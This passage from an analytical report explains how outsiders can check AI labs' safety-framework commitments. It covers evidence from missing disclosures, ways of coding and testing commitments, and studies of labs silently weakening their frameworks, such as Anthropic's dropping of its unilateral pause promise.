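The missing assessment more than doubles the estimate, but drift is still less likely than not, so a reader who accused every lab with such a gap would usually be wrong. The last row follows from the one above it, because if a missing assessment raises the estimate, finding one must lower it somewhat. For the same reason, a document can reassure a reader about drift only if it could also have worried them.

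Readers are most likely to misjudge how often a faithful lab would leave the assessment out. If 40% of faithful labs did so, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the new estimate to 27%. Readers can roughly estimate the right figure from the lab's older cards and other labs' cards.

Readers will also start from different priors. With a ratio of 3, someone who began at 5% ends at 14%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 75%. They still disagree about the lab even though they agree about the evidence, so a reviewer who publishes the ratio along with the verdict lets both of them update from their own priors.

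Economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely in every possible state of the world, and shows that only a neutral signal leaves beliefs unchanged whatever the reader's prior. A document can be neutral about one kind of drift and informative about another. For example, a card with results for every promised test is good evidence against a breach but nearly neutral about hollowing, since a lab can run every test with half the staff.

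### Counting the same evidence once

A reader can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, apart from their shared link to whether the lab has drifted. Suppose a reader notices the missing assessment, then reads a newspaper story about it, then sees that a watchdog has lowered the lab's rating because of it. Giving each a ratio of 3 and multiplying to get 27 would wrongly raise the estimate from 20% to 87%, because all three pieces reflect the same missing assessment.

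The correct answer is still 43%. The newspaper and the watchdog read the same card and would have reacted to the gap in the same way whether or not the lab had drifted, so their reactions have a ratio of 1 once the reader knows about the gap. The general rule is to ask how probable each new item is, *given what the reader already knows*, if the lab has drifted and if it has not.

Several omissions can also share a cause inside the lab. If three biology assessments disappear from a card because the lab moved all its biology results into a confidential annex, the omissions are evidence of only one decision.

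People find this hard even when they know exactly how the information reached them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. The second group could calculate the original four estimates from these numbers, so both groups had the same information.

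In one task the true number was 10 and the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The median guess was 8 in the first group but 9.1 in the second, because many people in the second group counted the 12 several times. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten tasks, in the direction expected from double-counting. The mistake cost the second group almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the repetition, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median was 0.68 in the second group and 0.05 in the first.

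Tripling the payment made people take longer but didn't reduce the error. Simplifying the problem to two computers and one average almost eliminated the error, and so did showing the same people both versions, which drew their attention to the repetition. A reviewer of AI labs can copy this remedy by noting each item's original source and striking out the repeats. This is harder than in the experiment because journalists often don't name their sources, and two stories may come from the same unhappy employee.

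### What silence means

Under certain conditions, a lab's silence is the worst possible sign. Suppose five labs have safety practices that deserve scores of 1 to 5. Each lab knows its own score and can publish it for free, and none can lie. If all five stay silent, readers will assume an average score of 3, so the lab with a 5 publishes. The silent labs now average 2.5, which gives the labs with 4 and 3 a reason to publish. The last two average 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes too. Only the lab with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

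Economists call this *unravelling*. The standard sources are Milgrom's paper and Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a seller may report or conceal any fact about a product but may not misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the seller does best by disclosing everything. If AI labs worked like this, nobody would need disclosure laws, and readers could assume that any gap in a system card hid bad news. But the argument holds only if readers can verify the facts, disclosure burdens the lab little, and readers are sceptical enough.

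Verification is the first assumption to fail, because Milgrom's buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," and no reader of a system card can. A lab may be silent about a test because it never ran it, so readers can't distinguish a lab that is withholding a bad result from one that has no result. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favorable ones. Someone who has time to read only the summary of a system card should likewise expect to see the most favorable results. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) also warns that developers can be selective about what goes into model cards and benchmark results.

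Disclosure can also be expensive, in which case only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Dranove and Jin (2010) observe in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones don't. They also describe sellers who withhold a good result for fear of having to publish a worse one later. A lab with a large safety team might not publish the team's size for this reason. And when bad news would hurt a whole industry, every company may withhold it, as cigarette makers did about long-term harm even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

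For AI labs, the main drawback of an announcement may be the information it gives rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed rivals how capable the model was. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that holds proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. A lab with a valuable lead loses more when the rival speeds up.

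Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning is worth 8 units to a lab and that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. When the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 6 units and a less advanced lab loses 2, so the expected losses per warning are 3 and 1. The advanced lab will issue a warning only if the burden of preparing it is less than 5 units, while the other lab will accept up to 7. The advanced lab therefore stays silent more often, even though its evidence is no weaker and it cares just as much about accidents.

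Ding's result is theoretical, and he says that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But it suggests that a lab may stay silent for reasons other than bad safety practice. It is also a reason not to measure labs' care by how many warnings they issue, because in the model the same labs issue more warnings when the reward for reporting is bigger. A lab that is silent in public may have reported confidentially to the authorities.

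Readers may not be suspicious enough of missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, whereas unravelling predicts that they would disclose nearly everything. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

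People who read AI labs' documents get very little of this feedback because they rarely find out what a lab left out, so they resemble the receivers who never learned. Labs, however, can watch how readers react to every card. The game was between strangers, so it can't show how large the effect is among specialists, but it suggests that a lab can benefit from leaving things out.

Silence is therefore strong evidence only when the innocent explanations are weak. If a lab never promised to publish a result, the likelihood ratio of its silence may be close to 1. The ratio is much higher if the lab promised the result, has published the same kind before without difficulty, and gives no reason for stopping. A promise to publish is valuable partly because it makes later silence more informative.

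A legal duty to publish has the same effect, but it can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose all their findings respond by looking for fewer. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. The state AI laws limit this problem for assessments that a lab's framework promises, because the lab must follow the framework, but they don't discourage a lab from dropping other tests it used to run.

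### Five questions to ask of a disclosure

Outsiders will seldom have good figures for a likelihood ratio, but they can still ask how easily a lab that had drifted from its commitments could have produced the same document as a lab that had kept them. Five questions cover the main ways this could happen. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Question | Likely to look the same either way | Could reveal drift |
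|---|---|---|
| **Is it specific?** | "We tested the model extensively" | Four outside testers spent 300 hours on the version the lab released |
| **Is it comparable over time?** | A different test for each model | The same test, run the same way on this model and the last one |
| **Is it costly to fake?** | A paragraph about the lab's values | Complete logs of every test run |
| **Is it timely?** | A yearly summary with no dates | A dated account within days of the decision |
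| **Is it outside the lab's sole control?** | Results that the lab selected | Results that an evaluator may publish without the lab's consent |

A vague statement can be true of almost any lab. Milgrom's buyer interprets vague statements by assuming the least impressive thing that fits the words. If a seller reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it doesn't exceed it by much. Similarly, a reader who learns that "at least one" outside group tested a model should assume that only one did.

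Even a specific figure can be useless on its own, because showing drift takes two measurements. A lab that reports 300 hours of testing may have done 100 hours before, or 1,000. When a lab has good reason to replace a test, it can keep its record usable by running the old and new tests on the same model, which shows how much of any later change comes from the switch.

A disclosure is hard to fake when it takes a dishonest lab more effort to produce than an honest one. A lab that ran its tests already has the logs and can publish them with little work beyond removing dangerous details. A lab that skipped the tests would have to invent thousands of plausible records and hope that no employee spoke up, whereas it could write a paragraph about its values as easily as an honest lab could.

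To judge whether a disclosure is timely, a reader needs the date of the conduct and the date of publication. A framework that a lab approved in January can't show how the lab made a decision about a model that June. An account published the following year may prove that the lab drifted, but by then customers may have used the model for months and moved on to its successor.

The last question is who decides what gets published. A lab that can choose whether to publish will publish good results more readily than bad ones, even if every published figure is accurate. An outside evaluator helps only if the lab can't veto or edit the findings, and the evaluator's financial ties to the lab matter too. Dranove and Jin note that the collapse of the energy company Enron raised doubts about firms that audited a client's accounts while selling it consulting services, and that American regulators then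 stopped accounting firms from doing both for the same client. A reader should therefore ask who pays the evaluator and whether it hopes for more work from the lab.

The answers should not be added up into a total score. Specific, comparable and prompt figures may have a ratio close to 1 if the lab could have made them up and nobody else can check them. A late disclosure can still be strong evidence about the period it covers.

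### When labs learn the test

One objection is that drifted labs will write token assessments once outsiders treat a missing one as a warning sign. In the example above, if only 25% of drifted labs then left the assessment out, compared with 20% of faithful ones, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.25. Finding the assessment missing would raise the estimated chance of drift from 20% to only 24%, and finding it in place would lower the estimate to 19% instead of 11%.

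A serious objection to any fixed checklist is that a lab could keep meeting it while its safety work got worse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites research by Diane Vaughan on how well-meant compliance systems can turn into box-ticking, where people keep up the form of a practice but gradually lose its substance. Report cards on heart surgeons similarly gave surgeons a reason to improve their figures without operating any better.

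But gaming weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others. A lab can produce a token assessment in an afternoon, whereas to report a long trial by an evaluator with the right to publish, it would have to either corrupt the evaluator or undergo the trial, as outsiders wanted. The remedy is to rely mainly on evidence that a lab can most easily produce by keeping its commitment, and to lower the ratio for anything that has become easy to imitate.

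Unpredictable checks also help. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that journals, conferences and funders audit research papers and projects at random, and that a lottery decide which claims an independent party must reproduce. Random selection prevents a cheat from preparing only the parts that inspectors usually examine. If a lab makes ten claims and three are false, an auditor who picks two at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one false claim. The paper also proposes that a committee log each decision to withhold something, including the reason, who can see the withheld material, and a date or condition for review. If labs kept such logs, readers could better judge which information was withheld for legitimate reasons.

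These ideas are untested proposals for academic research, where a journal can refuse a paper if its authors won't cooperate. An outsider reading a lab's documents can randomly choose which published claims to examine closely, and can keep the choice secret until they publish, but they can't make the lab hand over its records.

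## Turning published commitments into checkable tests

To check a lab's promises, outsiders must first pick them out of a safety framework that also contains definitions, background and descriptions of risk. A framework usually has a few dozen commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how labs revise their frameworks, counted 73 in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and 33 in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Outsiders can test some of them with a calendar and a saved copy of the framework, but others are worded so loosely that nothing the lab did could break them.

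### Saving the text and splitting it up

The first step is to save the dated text, not just a link to it, because labs sometimes replace a file without changing its web address or version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made only trivial corrections, but one narrowed Meta's framework to exclude models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

The reviewer should keep the original file, its web address, the date of download and a *hash* of the file. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. It can show that two copies are identical but not when the lab published them, so it is also worth asking the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, to capture the page on the same day.

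Next, the reviewer splits the text into individual commitments. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company or a named role within it, and it says what that party will do, intends to do or may do. A present-tense description of a practice, such as "we test every new model", also counts, because in a policy it works as a promise. Definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' duties and reports of past tests do not count. A sentence that promises both to commission an outside test and to publish the result should become two entries, since a lab could do one without the other.

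Each entry also gets a grade for strength. Zhu ranks "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense descriptions of practice strongest, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". The wording of lists matters too. A lab that promises to test for "risks including cyberattacks" must test for cyberattacks, but if it promises to test for "risks such as cyberattacks", cyberattacks are only an example.

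These rules are a useful starting point but not a proven standard. In Zhu's study, language models repeated the coding from an existing list of commitments, so the study can't show whether two people would split a framework into the same commitments.

### Writing the test in advance

For each commitment, the reviewer records the trigger that brings it into force, the threshold, the action the lab promises, the person responsible, the deadline, and the consequence if the lab fails to act. If the text omits one of these, the reviewer leaves that entry blank, because filling in what the lab probably meant would credit it with a commitment it never made. The reviewer then writes a dated note of what observation would show a breach and where to look for it.

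The date on which a reviewer writes down a test matters because people can adjust their reading of a promise once they know what the lab did. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A reviewer who had written, when xAI set the limit, that any public release above 50% would be a breach could not be accused of inventing that reading afterwards. They might also have noticed that the limit's scope was unclear and asked xAI about it before the release. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the number with a qualitative standard.

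The next table applies the procedure to two commitments from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026.

| | Changelog (section 7.1) | Outside experts (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Changes and justifications "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| **Trigger** | An update to the framework | None |
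| **Threshold** | The update is "material", a term OpenAI does not define | None |
| **Action** | Publish the changes and the reasons for them | Possibly ask for advice |
| **Responsible** | OpenAI's legal department oversees updates | Nobody |
| **Deadline** | 30 days after the update | None |
| **Consequence** | None in the text, but California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million | None |
| **What would show a breach** | A saved copy reveals a material change, and 30 days later no changelog covers it | Nothing |

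The reviewer still has to decide which changes count as "material". Zhu treats a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. OpenAI might prefer a narrower definition, so the reviewer should state which definition the review used.

Reviewers also need to date the update. Suppose the copy saved on September 1 has the old text and the copy saved on September 8 has the new text. OpenAI made the change during that week, so the changelog is due by October 8 at the latest. If it is still missing on October 9, OpenAI has broken the commitment under the reviewers' definition. In the same sentence, OpenAI promises to present material updates to two boards or their committees. Outsiders can't see those meetings, so reviewers should mark that promise "not observable" rather than "kept".

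The promise about experts has no such test, because OpenAI could consult fifty experts or none and neither would show a breach. The entry is still worth keeping. If three system cards in a row name outside testers and the fourth names none, that is some evidence of drift, though not of a breach.

A strongly worded commitment can also be untestable. OpenAI also writes that a model "is not deployed" if its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce them enough. That wording is at the top of Zhu's scale, but because OpenAI itself judges which risks are acceptable and adjusts its safeguards "as appropriate", no outsider could show that a model's risks had exceeded acceptable levels.

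Commitments that depend on competitors are even harder to check. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind considers how much riskier its model is than competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, and that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. An outsider checking such a decision would have to assess two companies' models and know how the lab had compared them.

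The standard can also weaken while every lab keeps its commitment. As a hypothetical example, if each lab may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, seven successive releases at that limit would almost double the risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

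### How specific the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and published a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

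These scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises. A low score is therefore not evidence of drift, and a company that promises little has few commitments to drift from. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The 54% is harder to excuse, because each of the practices behind it had already been published by at least one AI company.

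The detailed results suggest which entries a reviewer will most often leave blank. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

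The scores are also becoming outdated. Six of the twelve companies have published new versions of their frameworks in 2026, according to Zhu's records, so anyone who cites a score should check which version it describes.

### From wording to conduct: the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

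Much of the text was too vague to score directly, such as the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues took 30 passages from the commitments, turned each into a yes-or-no question and set a standard of evidence for it. To pass the trust and safety question, a company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

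Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each question, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is modest, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. It is a good reason for two reviewers to write their tests separately, because where they disagree, the commitment itself may be ambiguous.

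The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have protected its weights. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and too much detail could help thieves, so their silence is weak evidence of a broken promise. But the risk of theft does not fully excuse that silence, because at least one company had published enough to pass each security question.

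High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either. A reviewer therefore needs four possible results for each test: kept, broken, not observable and not applicable.

### One voluntary document, one legal document

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two frameworks, one of which was written to serve as the framework that California can enforce. A reviewer has to know which of the two a commitment comes from.

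| Document | Legal role | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy** (since September 2023) | Voluntary | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research; safeguards; regular Risk Reports |
| **Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework** (since December 2025) | Framework under SB 53 and other rules | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation; protection of model weights; incident response |
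| **OpenAI: Preparedness Framework** (version 2, April 2025) | Voluntary | Thresholds in three areas of capability; safeguards required before release; who recommends, decides and oversees |
| **OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework** (since May 2026) | Framework under SB 53; public summary for the EU code | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; security; incident response; model reports; rules for updates |

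Anthropic and OpenAI give similar accounts of how their own safety policies relate to their compliance frameworks. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its compliance framework would serve SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says the governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In Europe, the governance framework only summarizes a fuller document, so the public can't code the complete text.

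Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, objects that Anthropic's detailed promises are in the document that doesn't bind the company. She argues that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI's governance framework, which California can enforce, is also vaguer about safeguards than its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The governance framework's highest cyber tier closely resembles the *Preparedness Framework*'s "Critical" threshold. Both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The governance framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards at any tier, so OpenAI could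 omit a safeguard that its voluntary policy requires without clearly violating the enforceable one.

But the legal document is stronger in some respects. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy currently has no threshold, and OpenAI's contains the 30-day changelog promise. However, some of the easiest promises to check are voluntary, such as Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which anyone can check from the dates. Missing a report would be drift, but it would not by itself break a promise in the compliance framework. The reviewer should therefore code both documents and record which one each entry came from.

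Both pairs also show why saved copies matter. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The changelog for its compliance framework lists the original of December 19, 2025 and revisions of March 2, June 8 and July 24, 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosted them. According to the June entry, Anthropic adopted a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the old text, a reader can't tell whether the new threshold is stricter or looser.

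OpenAI's voluntary baseline may soon change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI has named the governance framework as its framework under SB 53, so on that reading it could rewrite the Preparedness Framework without having to publish a justification within 30 days. To judge the decisions about Astra, a reviewer needs a copy of the text that applied when OpenAI made them.

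### The case for flexible wording

Labs have to write frameworks for abilities that no model has yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that it is hard to make safety documentation as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which the company is only beginning to learn how to assess. An arbitrary numerical threshold would be easy to check but might have little to do with the danger.

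A precise threshold can also bias a lab's assessment of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a lab that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Looser wording relieves this pressure only by giving the lab more freedom to go ahead, and it leaves outsiders with less to check. Having someone outside the lab measure the model's capabilities would address the conflict of interest more directly.

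Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it requires disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. The policy writer Dean Ball argues, in Gallagher's summary, that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. These are good reasons for the law to let labs choose their own standards, but they don't justify a lab being vague about the standards it has chosen.

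Technical uncertainty is a better excuse for not setting a risk threshold than for not saying who will decide and by when. A lab that can't yet measure manipulation could still promise that a particular executive will make the decision before each release and publish the reasons within 30 days. OpenAI already commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If it published those conditions with each model, outsiders could watch for them, and OpenAI wouldn't have to set a numerical threshold years in advance.

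## Comparing successive versions of a safety framework

A lab that revises its safety framework usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog at the back of the document or a blog post. Readers who rely on that account learn only what the lab chose to mention. In September 2026 Zhu compared such accounts with the frameworks themselves, for twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Zhu recorded 710 commitments and checked whether each one had changed and whether the lab had disclosed the change.

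### Tracing one commitment at a time

For each comparison, Zhu listed the commitments in the older version, then looked in the newer version for the passage on the same subject, even if the lab had moved or reworded it. Zhu classified each commitment as *retained*, *strengthened*, *weakened*, *removed*, *relocated* (moved to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations) or *added* (present only in the newer version). If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

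For every material change, Zhu then read only the lab's own account and asked whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog told readers that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews may be half as frequent.
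- **Silent.** In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The 2025 version has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient version does not:

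strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

For example, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, contained 41 commitments. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI kept 9 of them without material change, strengthened 2, and weakened, removed or relocated 30. It also added 10, for a total of 2 + 30 + 10 = 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 10 / 42, or 24%.

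The same calculation gives these results for the eight revisions that came with an account. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0** | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| **Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0** | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
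| **OpenAI Beta to 2** | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0** | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1** | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| **Meta 1.1 to 2** | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft 1 to 2026** | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| **Naver 2024 to 2.0** | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
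| **All eight** | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu left them out of the rates because there was nothing to compare the texts with. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### Which changes labs leave out

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Because many commitments did not change at all, the weakened, removed and relocated ones were about 43% of those in the older versions. The 75% also excludes the 173 commitments that labs added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. However, adding a promise to publish a new kind of report does not make up for dropping a promise to pause.

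Labs were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Labs usually named the subject of a weakening but often left out the direction of the change, as Microsoft did with its "cadence".

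Zhu does not conclude that labs do this on purpose. The employees who write a changelog may simply be proud of the new features they worked on. A vague entry such as "updated", "refined" or "adjusted" is still a reason to compare the two passages, because it more likely describes a weakening than a strengthening.

### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the texts. A Claude model proposed the first set of codes. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest, using rules Zhu had written and with a hypothesis already in mind. Later checks also relied on Claude models, and tested whether other models would apply the rules the same way, but not whether people would.

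The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the lab had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On announcements, two Claude models not used in the earlier coding scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

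The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to such judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and moved many of them from "silent" to "partly announced", while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the lab had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

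Anthropic made all the models that coded the changes, and its own two revisions account for 165 of the 392. There is no evidence that this biased the results, but it is another reason to want human coders. Zhu has published the texts, the rules and the coding sheet, so anyone can check a sample. Until someone does, the individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentages, because a reader can verify each one by comparing two passages.

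### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic announced the most disputed change in the study. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic had loosened this promise once before. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised that if the required safeguards were not ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, which described the new version as maintaining Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The framework kept a narrower promise until version 2.2. If a model in training turned out to need stronger security than Anthropic had, Anthropic would pause training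 until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the unilateral promise with three promises that depend on competitors. These mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
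|---|---|
| **Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close** | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has it under control** | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

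None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. The older text made no exception for such a race.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

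Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that the old policy was heading for a requirement Anthropic could not meet. People generally understood the policy's next levels to demand protection against government-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

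A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed the rest of the world into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because a lab can go a long time without being able to show either that a danger is low or that it is high. For example, more than nine months after Anthropic adopted precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of its models helping novices make weapons was high. In Karnofsky's view, a company that stopped work during such a period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

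Karnofsky also thought the old commitment was already doing harm. It put pressure on risk assessments, and its distant goals gave staff little direction. An ambitious but achievable goal had worked much better. Karnofsky believes that without the policy's requirement, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If the promise had always depended on what competitors did, the critic argued, Anthropic could have written it that way. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders stop agreeing with it. Other critics said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust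 its safeguards, not to remove the link between danger and pausing, and that some had chosen careers because of that link.

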